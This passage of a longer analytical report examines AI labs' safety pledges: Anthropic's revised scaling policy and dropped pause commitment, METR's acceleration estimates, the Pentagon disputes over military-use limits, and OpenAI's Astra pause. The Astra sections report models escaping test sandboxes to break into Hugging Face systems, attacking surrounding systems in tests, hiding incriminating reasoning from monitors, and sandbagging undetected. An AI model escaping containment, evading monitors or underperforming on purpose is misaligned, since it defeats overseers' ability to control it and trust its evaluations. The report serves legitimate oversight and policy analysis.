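Three smaller revisions followed, which Anthropic (2026) lists on the policy's web page. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company was still free to pause whenever it saw fit, but did not commit it to doing so. Later that month, version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, redefined the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. As of November 2026, the page's latest dated entry was a Risk Report from August.

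### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky helped METR, the evaluation group, develop the idea of such policies in 2023, before he worked at Anthropic. He began pushing for something like version 3.0 in February 2025 and led the work on it.

Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that within two years their models would reach thresholds at which the old policy required protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no way to build that protection in time except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be the same. He thought some companies close behind would treat a pause as an opportunity to catch up, raise money and recruit.

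A pause might still have been worthwhile if it had alarmed governments into acting. Karnofsky doubted that it would, because a company that paused on evidence as inconclusive as Anthropic's would seem to be raising a false alarm. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But those results did not prove that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial had not settled the matter either.

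Williams and Freund largely accepted this reasoning and concluded that, if only regulation could solve the problem, Anthropic should have been pressing harder for it. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, complained that the company's leaders had rarely said publicly that competition was forcing them into choices they thought dangerous.

Karnofsky said he had never thought it was a good idea for careful companies to slow down alone, and that the poor prospects for regulation had been clear for some time by 2026. His argument therefore explains why the promise was unwise much better than it explains why Anthropic made it and was still repeating it in March 2025.

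Karnofsky also raised a concern about honesty in testing. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to stop or slow down, which would have hurt it enormously. He said he felt great pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he didn't think the company had made any unreasonable judgments.

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, one threshold was a model's ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but admitted that ruling out that capability was becoming hard and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. As a precaution, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced this threshold with a much higher one, the ability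 to compress two years of AI progress into one.

Any pledge triggered by the speaker's own findings has this weakness, which grows as the promised action becomes more expensive. Two remedies are to remove the consequence and to let someone else make the finding. Version 3.0 did little of the second. Williams and Freund pointed out that Anthropic would still set its own goals, judge its own progress and decide what to leave out of its reports.

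Finally, Karnofsky denied that the policy had ever bound Anthropic irrevocably, because the company could always revise it. He had thought of the first version as a draft to improve on. He wanted people to judge each change on its merits, without assuming that any loosening was dishonourable. But he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

He is right that the texts allowed revisions, but other people had made decisions based on that impression. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argued that Anthropic had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary promises when governments were more willing to regulate. Thomas agreed that the policy had played some part in recruitment. He disputed the point about regulation because the early policies were meant to show lawmakers what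 a rule could look like.

Thomas also said that many staff could see early discussion of something like version 3.0 from January 2025. So when Anthropic described its policy that March as a public commitment not to train dangerous models without safeguards, some employees were already discussing how to replace it. They had not yet decided to do so, and the board approved the new version only shortly before its release, but people relying on the March statement would have wanted to know about the discussions.

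The critics were closer to Karnofsky's position than the tone of the argument suggests. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had broken promises and should be trusted less for it, but he also thanked the company for saying so in advance. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wanted the company held to account for breaking its promises. Williams and Freund had never expected Anthropic to pause. They preferred that it change the policy openly rather than fall behind, or keep the promise on paper and invoke the exception when the time came. They worried most that other companies would weaken their own commitments without offering the same extra transparency.

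### An exception that Anthropic never used

Anthropic did not invoke the exception in version 2. The exception required that a competitor had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic would also have had to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own models, and make the case for regulation to the US government. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen".

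Anthropic amended the policy instead of using the exception, so it did not have to meet the exception's conditions. The board had to approve the new text and consult the Trust, and Anthropic had to publish it by the day it took effect. Karnofsky objected to the suggestion that Anthropic can revise its policy whenever it likes, because this revision took him a year of hard work. But the obstacles were all internal, since nobody outside the company had a veto and the Trust only had to be consulted.

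Karnofsky had considered leaving the old text in place until Anthropic needed the exception. He decided against it partly because staff would have been working from two incompatible plans. He also expected that invoking the exception would alarm nobody, and that other companies would learn they could scrap such promises as soon as keeping them became inconvenient. Critics made much the same argument against the amendment.

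Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training before the commitment required a pause, so nobody can show that it trained a model its policy forbade at the time. For the same reason, its record up to then is weak evidence that it would have paused when required. The closest thing to a test came nine months later, under the new rules.

### The acceleration threshold of November 2026

The new threshold for AI research concerns the speed of progress. Anthropic can reach it in two ways, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The first is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is to "observe or expect" as much progress in a year as it would normally see in two, provided that automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase and the trend looks likely to speed up further.

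In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the private version, thought the public one understated the acceleration and calculated that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible" that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

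METR published that review on 5 November together with a broader study. Its staff had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the group took no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models. Its main measure combines many tests into a single score:

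| How METR measured it | Speed compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that growth in training compute did not explain the increase. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the figures may not apply to messier work. METR also found nothing that would obviously stop the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took this as a sign that full automation of AI research might be less than a year away.

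Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. On 26 October it had filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American law requires for such a sale, and it then amended the document twice. Zinner compared the three versions. In the first, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...". It did not say which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. On 9 November, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself.

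Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop or slow down. Its plan at this point is to:

- run ambitious research projects on security;
- record all critical AI development work and have AI search the records for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff or by AI systems;
- test systematically whether its models have dangerous aims;
- get better at finding jailbreaks than all the outsiders it pays to look for them;
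- report on all of this, subject to outside review.

Anthropic would have a duty to delay only in the two situations described above. It had several strong competitors, so it could hardly claim to have clear evidence that no one else was close.

The old policy would have required more. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had previously defined its highest threshold for AI research as two years of progress in one. On Karnofsky's reading, reaching that threshold would have forced the company either to protect its models against states or to pause. The old threshold concerned what a particular model could do, so a forecast might not have triggered it on 10 November. But if Anthropic's forecast is right, the old promise would have applied soon afterwards. The company dropped this pledge, its most demanding, less than nine months before announcing that it had reached the point, by its new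 definition, where the pledge would have begun to matter.

That timing fits Kydland and Prescott's account of a plan that is no longer the best one when the time comes to carry it out. Karnofsky had foreseen this, and he acted in February partly because he thought the last possible moment might come soon and a change then would look much worse.

### Reports in place of a pause

Only the disclosure part of the pledge remains, so the quality of that disclosure matters a lot. METR has been the main judge of it. METR, then called ARC Evals, also originated the idea for the policy, as Anthropic acknowledged in 2023.

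In March, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 mostly presented its evidence clearly. But in May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in the February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how people used its model, but METR thought the survey showed little because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration in AI research.

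In November METR also complained that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative about the speed of Anthropic's research. The stated aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists the kinds of evidence that are missing, as the two had agreed it would. The company's reason is serious, since publishing faster research methods could make the race worse. But the removal also means that outsiders have to take METR's word for the main finding, and Anthropic's word for the forecast behind its announcement of 10 November.

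Still, unlike the pause, this arrangement led to an outside review. METR examined Anthropic's private figures and published its disagreement with the company's public account. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The review may have contributed to the announcement, although Anthropic had told investors, before METR published anything, that the threshold was near.

None of this suggests that Anthropic would slow down alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the share prospectus as meaning that the company would accept outside evaluators working inside it, but would slow its research only if the whole industry did. In the prospectus, Anthropic presents AI that improves AI as central to its business and warns that without it the company will lose to its rivals.

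## Limits on military use at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic's policy dropping its pause commitment took effect, US defense secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to abandon another pledge and threatened to punish it if it refused. Anthropic had pledged not to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. The company kept these limits, and the Pentagon cancelled its contracts.

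Google and OpenAI had also limited military use of their AI, in broader terms. Each withdrew its limit before signing a contract worth up to $200 million to build AI for the Pentagon.

### Google's promise not to build weapons

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for which Google supplied software to analyse drone footage. Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract. That June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons, other technology whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates international norms. Pichai said Google would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

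Pichai's statement was a promise rather than a forecast, and it had no end date or exceptions, though he wrote that Google was willing to adapt its approach as it learned. In October 2018 Google pulled out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the certifications it needed, so it might have lost anyway. In 2022 it won a share of the replacement contract.

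Google deleted the list on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the new principles in a post that day. They described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. They also wanted companies and governments that share democratic values to work together on AI that supports national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but it no longer rules out weapons.

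These reasons explain why Google wanted to do more military work, but not why it also dropped its promise against surveillance that violates international norms. A democracy should have little need for such surveillance. The pledge had also become much less useful to Google. In 2018 it helped calm a staff revolt, but by 2024 the company was confident enough to fire dozens of employees after protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

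Google, Anthropic and xAI signed Pentagon contracts five months after Google deleted the list. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, described more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". According to Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, Google and xAI later accepted a clause allowing "all lawful use" and removed some restrictions from their models.

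Google had already withdrawn its promise on weapons before this contract, so the contract isn't evidence that Google broke it. The promise might not have ruled out the contract anyway, since much of what the Pentagon calls warfighting doesn't involve building a weapon. But Google withdrew the promise when military AI was becoming a real business, which is when the promise would have started to matter.

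### OpenAI's ban and its 2026 agreement

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy barred customers from using its models for "military and warfare". A usage policy is a weaker pledge than Google's because it sets rules for customers, which the company can rewrite whenever it likes. The public can still learn from it which business the company will turn away.

On 10 January 2024 OpenAI removed those words but kept a narrower ban on using its services to harm people or develop weapons. The company said it wanted clearer rules, and that the old wording might have ruled out useful work such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. That is a fair objection to a blanket military ban, but OpenAI could have addressed it with an exception for defensive work.

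OpenAI signed its own Pentagon contract in June 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the Pentagon would pay $2 million up front and up to $200 million in total for prototypes in "both warfighting and enterprise domains". Early in 2026, OpenAI accepted the "all lawful uses" clause for a version of ChatGPT on the military's internal AI site. Unlike Google and xAI, it kept the standard safeguards on the model, according to Semafor.

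On 27 February 2026, the deadline Hegseth had set for Anthropic, OpenAI signed an agreement covering the military's classified networks. In OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company set out three red lines and published some of the contract's wording. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) The contract allows use "for all lawful purposes", with these restrictions:

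| OpenAI's red line | Restriction in the published contract |
|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with existing surveillance law |
| No directing of autonomous weapons | No independent direction of such weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | No taking over decisions for which the same rules require human approval |

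OpenAI's red lines are absolute, but the restrictions in its Pentagon contract apply only as far as existing rules do. The contract cites a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons that requires testing and human judgement but doesn't ban such weapons. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) concluded that the deal allows any use the government considers legal.

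OpenAI answered that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes could not loosen it. The published wording only partly supports this, because it gives a date for the weapons directive but none in the phrase about Pentagon policy requiring human control.

OpenAI tightened the surveillance terms on 2 March, after critics objected. The new wording bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from commercial suppliers. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Altman said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use OpenAI's services without a further change to the contract. Public criticism therefore improved the terms within days, though the meaning of "intentional" is still open to dispute.

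OpenAI's better argument is about enforcement. It provides the models only through the cloud, controls their safeguards, and has engineers with security clearance working alongside the military. It says fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the agreement doesn't allow. By this argument, OpenAI can see and block a forbidden use, while a company with only a contract clause has to trust its customer. But OpenAI would have to be willing to refuse the Pentagon during classified work, and it had just seen how the Pentagon treated a company that refused.

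Outsiders can't check much of this. The contract papers the Pentagon released to The Intercept included a clause calling for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". Another document, signed on 6 February, suggested that OpenAI had agreed to that version. OpenAI said it had rejected the clause and that it wasn't in the final contract. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then retracted this. The Pentagon later backed OpenAI's account, but neither gave The Intercept the full contract.

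OpenAI has so far lost nothing by keeping its three red lines, because its agreement let it keep the Pentagon as a customer. The company may still keep to them when the Pentagon asks for something that crosses them.

### How Anthropic came to refuse

Anthropic had never objected to military work in general. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic had been the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. The military used Claude for intelligence analysis, among other things.

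Anthropic's limits were already in its contract with the Pentagon. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, the Pentagon asked Anthropic in the fall of 2025 to remove its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two. It kept the restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare because it did not believe Claude was safe for either.

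In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). When he met Amodei on 24 February, he demanded that Anthropic accept the language by the 27th or be designated a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the military. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential.

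Amodei refused the demand on 26 February, saying Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to it (Fortune, 2026). The company said the Pentagon's latest contract language had made "virtually no progress" on either limit, but that Anthropic was still willing to negotiate.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop all commercial activity with the company. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* repeated that the company supported every other lawful national security use. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days.

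### What the refusal cost

The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude, according to a court order reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was close to finishing moving its classified work off Claude.

The total loss is less certain than the lost contracts. Anthropic told a court that cancellations could reach hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that by September the company said the designation had cost it billions in lost business. Anthropic had a reason to stress the damage in its lawsuit, but also a reason to reassure its customers. On 5 March, Amodei told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War*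 (2026) that the vast majority of them would not be affected, because the formal letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

Both accounts can be true. The letter was much narrower than Hegseth's order to contractors, but a customer that also sells to the military might drop Claude to be safe. Even without the disputed billions, Anthropic lost a contract worth up to $200 million and its place on the classified networks.

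### The courts disagree

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company went to two courts on 9 March.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court in San Francisco | Blocked the government's measures for the time being |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court in Washington | Refused to suspend the other designation during the case |
| 27 August | Federal district court in San Francisco | Struck down the designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors |
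| 25 September | Federal appeals court in Washington | Upheld the other designation by two votes to one |

In the August ruling, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair process before acting. Weinger (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, quoted her as calling the measures "illegal and baseless". Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but noted that it had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which made little sense if it feared sabotage.

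The majority of the court in Washington rejected the retaliation claim and found that the Pentagon had ample support for treating Claude as a risk. In April the same court had been reluctant to manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, and had described the harm to Anthropic as relatively contained.

Neither case is over. The government's appeal in the San Francisco case was still open in October. Anthropic asked the full Washington court on 13 October to rehear its case, and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic therefore entered December with one designation struck down and the other still keeping Claude out of the Pentagon's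 systems.

### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon's main objection was to a supplier deciding what the military may do. Acting attorney general Todd Blanche, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, said operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". On this view, a company's chief executive should not be able to forbid a use that Congress and the courts allow, because voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic.

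The majority in Washington also took seriously the practical worry that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail. Commanders can plan around limits they know about, but it is harder to plan around a model that might refuse halfway through, particularly if the company and the military disagree about what counts as surveillance or autonomy.

Some critics of military AI are uneasy about corporate limits too. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept she was worried about private companies making decisions in warfare that are the duty of states. She also feared that "minimal refusal" would mean few or no safeguards.

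These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but weaker reasons to try to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor, and they don't support forcing it to supply Claude. Anthropic also said AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and a developer knows things about reliability that its customers don't. The company could lift that limit later if AI becomes reliable enough. It opposed domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, and better technology wouldn't remove that objection.

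The two limits seem to have had little immediate effect on military operations. Amodei wrote that, as far as Anthropic knew, they had not held back the military's use of Claude. OpenAI said the Pentagon regarded mass domestic surveillance as illegal and had no plans for it. So Anthropic and the Pentagon were mostly fighting over who would decide future cases.

### Why this pledge held

Conviction is the simplest explanation for Amodei's refusal. He refused in public, under a deadline, knowing that the government might use an emergency law against his company. But Anthropic's leaders had just dropped the pause commitment because stopping alone would achieve little, and the same argument applied here. Google, xAI and OpenAI were all willing to supply the Pentagon on its terms, so Anthropic's refusal could keep only Claude, not AI in general, out of surveillance or weapons.

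The difference in what Anthropic stood to lose probably mattered more. A long pause might have ended its position as a leading lab, while refusing the Pentagon meant losing one large customer and an uncertain number of others. In the rule of thumb from the first section, the gain from breaking the pledge, g, was large but limited, and Anthropic's reputation for caution, v, was valuable with staff and customers everywhere.

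The form of Anthropic's pledge also made it easier to keep. The limits were already in a signed contract, so Anthropic only had to refuse a change, whereas OpenAI's 20% computing pledge required executives to allocate scarce chips again every quarter. If Anthropic had given in, the Pentagon would have known at once and the public soon afterwards, while OpenAI could fall short quietly for a long time.

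Both limits were also short enough to fit in a headline. Most people can understand a refusal to spy on Americans or to let a machine decide whom to kill, but few could have said when Anthropic's old policy required a pause. Anthropic conceded most of its other restrictions before the dispute became public. This made the two it cared about most easier to defend, but it also meant that the pledge as a whole did not survive the negotiations.

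Employees may have added pressure, though most of the visible evidence comes from other companies. Groups of OpenAI and Google employees, whom Anthropic competes to hire, filed briefs supporting Anthropic in both courts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's dockets, including its entry *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But the briefs came after the refusal, so they aren't evidence of what moved Amodei in February.

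### Did Anthropic profit from refusing?

A more cynical view is that the refusal was good business. Anthropic got weeks of publicity as the company that stood up to the government, and within days its Claude app became the top free app in Apple's American store. If Anthropic gained more than it lost by refusing, keeping the pledge wasn't a sacrifice, and we learn much less from the fact that the company kept it.

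A place in the app chart reflects a burst of downloads and is weak evidence of how many people stayed or paid. Anthropic's sales were already growing fast before the dispute, so it is hard to isolate any lasting gain in revenue or recruits. Its lost Pentagon contracts are much easier to count. Amodei also could not have relied on a gain when he decided. On 26 February he faced a designation that no American company had ever received, and he could not know how customers or judges would respond.

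Bayes' rule, which Barro's model uses, shows how much the strength of the refusal as evidence depends on how likely an uncommitted company was to refuse. Suppose an observer had thought it equally likely that Anthropic was truly committed to the two limits or was keeping them only while that suited it. If an uncommitted company would have refused with a probability of 30%, the refusal raises the observer's belief in Anthropic's commitment from 50% to 77%. If refusal looked attractive enough to make that probability 80%, the belief rises only to 56%. These numbers are invented, but given the threats, 30% seems closer to the truth than 80%.

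It is harder to say whether the pledge itself made the difference, because leaders with the same convictions might have refused the same demand without having published or signed any limits. Google and OpenAI had withdrawn their limits and accepted the Pentagon's clause, which suggests that the limits mattered. But companies with weaker convictions are also more likely to withdraw their limits, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the limits from the effect of the convictions. The contract is the best reason to think the pledge had some effect of its own, because it made giving in a deliberate and visible act.

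The government punished Anthropic for keeping its word, the reverse of Barro and Gordon's model, in which people punish a speaker for breaking it. Even if Anthropic wins in both courts, it will have spent months excluded from military work while its competitors took over. Any lab considering similar limits now has to take that into account, and may prefer wording like OpenAI's, which is less likely to lead to a confrontation with the Pentagon.

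## OpenAI's safety framework and the Astra training pause of August 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. Since December 2023 its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, had committed it to halt work on any model that became dangerous enough. Anthropic had removed a similar promise in February, before it ever applied, but OpenAI's was still in place when a model called Astra seemed to reach that level of danger.

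### What the framework required

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI planned to grade each model's level of danger twice, once without safeguards and once with them. The second grade would determine what the company could do with the model. OpenAI also described a hypothetical case in which staff forecast that a model will reach Critical, the highest level, in cybersecurity within six months. The chief executive agrees with the forecast, and the company stops training the model until the safeguards are ready.

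The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. Both versions define Critical partly by zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws that nobody has yet had a chance to fix.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical cyber ability | Zero-day exploits for all software, or novel attacks on hardened targets, without human help | The same, except that exploits for "many hardened real-world critical systems" are enough |
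| Further development | Only if safeguards reduce the risk to "high" | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security for this level; safeguards must then "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Release | Only if safeguards reduce the risk to "medium" | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks it is warranted and feasible |
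| Careless rivals | Not mentioned | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, on conditions |

The 2025 version made the cyber threshold easier to reach, since a model no longer had to be able to break all software. OpenAI also promised "stronger requirements" for safeguards in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). But it had replaced a grade with a judgement about whether the safeguards were good enough, because it had come to think that rerunning the same ability tests on a model with safeguards was a flawed way to measure the safeguards.

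OpenAI's safety framework listed security controls for the High level but none for Critical, the level above it. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. That forecast seems to have been wrong, because on 18 August 2026, eleven days after announcing that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI was still saying it would revise the framework.

The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decisions. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff recommends what to do, but the company's leaders appoint its members and can act without it. The board can reverse the leaders' decisions.

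The clause about rivals is an escape clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. Anthropic had added a similar exception to its own policy six months earlier, but that exception required Anthropic to press for regulation rather than to keep stronger safeguards than the rival.

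OpenAI did not invoke the clause in any of its announcements about Astra. It restricted Astra even though freely available models already had similar abilities, according to Nick Mo, who runs a security company. Mo told Infosecurity Magazine that limiting legitimate customers' access only made cybersecurity harder.

### From the Hugging Face attack to the pause

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that two of them, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, escaped their test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) counts at least three escapes by OpenAI's agents in three weeks, all with safeguards deliberately lowered for testing.

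OpenAI responded by stopping its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools on its research computers. It restored limited access fairly quickly, then went through the affected projects one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. In the first week of August, OpenAI staff told the Black Hat security conference that the company was slowing its testing while it improved security (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

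On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. It published this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, let the rest continue, and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent.

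On 18 August OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause, which had already ended, and the hold on its largest planned reinforcement learning run. A "significant number" of Astra projects were also still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety research first.

OpenAI gave different reasons for the different stops:

| What stopped | How long | Main reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
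| Advanced models running code or using internet tools in research | Briefly for some work, weeks for other work | The Hugging Face incident |
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Hardening its systems after the incident |
| Astra work below the new security standard | From 7 August, until each project complied | Possible Critical cyber ability |
| The largest planned run | Until 28 August | Safer training systems and more evidence of alignment |

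### The restart and the release

OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, once its new safety and security requirements were in place. It announced this four days later in *Path to Astra* (2026), and said it was still holding back some smaller experiments. In the same post it confirmed that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity and judged its safeguards good enough for release.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), it went first to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted security users, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow "in the coming days". A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was out by November.

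OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI gave the cybersecurity rating after its experts watched Astra find unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system and exploit them without hints. An outside firm, Irregular, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

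OpenAI therefore chose the stricter rating, although the evidence left some room for a milder one. The stricter rating meant some weeks of security work. At Anthropic, Holden Karnofsky had felt pressure toward a milder rating, because a stricter one could have meant a pause of years. A lab is more likely to admit that it has crossed a threshold if it can manage the consequences.

### Whether OpenAI met its own conditions

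Read literally, the 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified a standard for protecting such a model. OpenAI never halted all development of Astra. It might answer that on 7 August it only suspected the model was Critical, and that it announced stricter controls the same day. But if a list of controls drawn up that quickly satisfied the condition, the promised halt could have lasted less than a day.

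The framework's second condition is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development and before release. OpenAI says it met this one. The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient. They relied on an internal report, which the system card only summarizes.

Some of the published evidence supports them. Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private firms tried to defeat the full set of safeguards and found no method serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI also based a test on the Hugging Face attack to see whether a model given a very hard task would attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

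Other results in the same system card are less comforting. OpenAI relies partly on monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and it found Astra better than its predecessor at keeping incriminating content out of it. When researchers told Astra to do badly on ability tests without being noticed, the monitors mostly missed it. OpenAI concluded that if Astra did this without being told to, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". The UK's AI Security Institute also found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute had limited time and could not finish testing how Astra behaves as an agent.

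The tests mostly measured what Astra could do when told to misbehave, so none of this proves that the leaders were wrong. But "sufficiently minimize" is loose enough that OpenAI could report all these weaknesses and still meet its condition. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI would have needed a "medium" grade to release the model. That would have been a clearer test, though OpenAI would still have done the grading, and limiting access to trusted users could have counted towards the grade.

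OpenAI added a missing standard to its framework while it was already building Astra, the model the standard was for, and then judged for itself that it had met the standard. It did not visibly loosen the framework to allow Astra to proceed.

### What caused the pause

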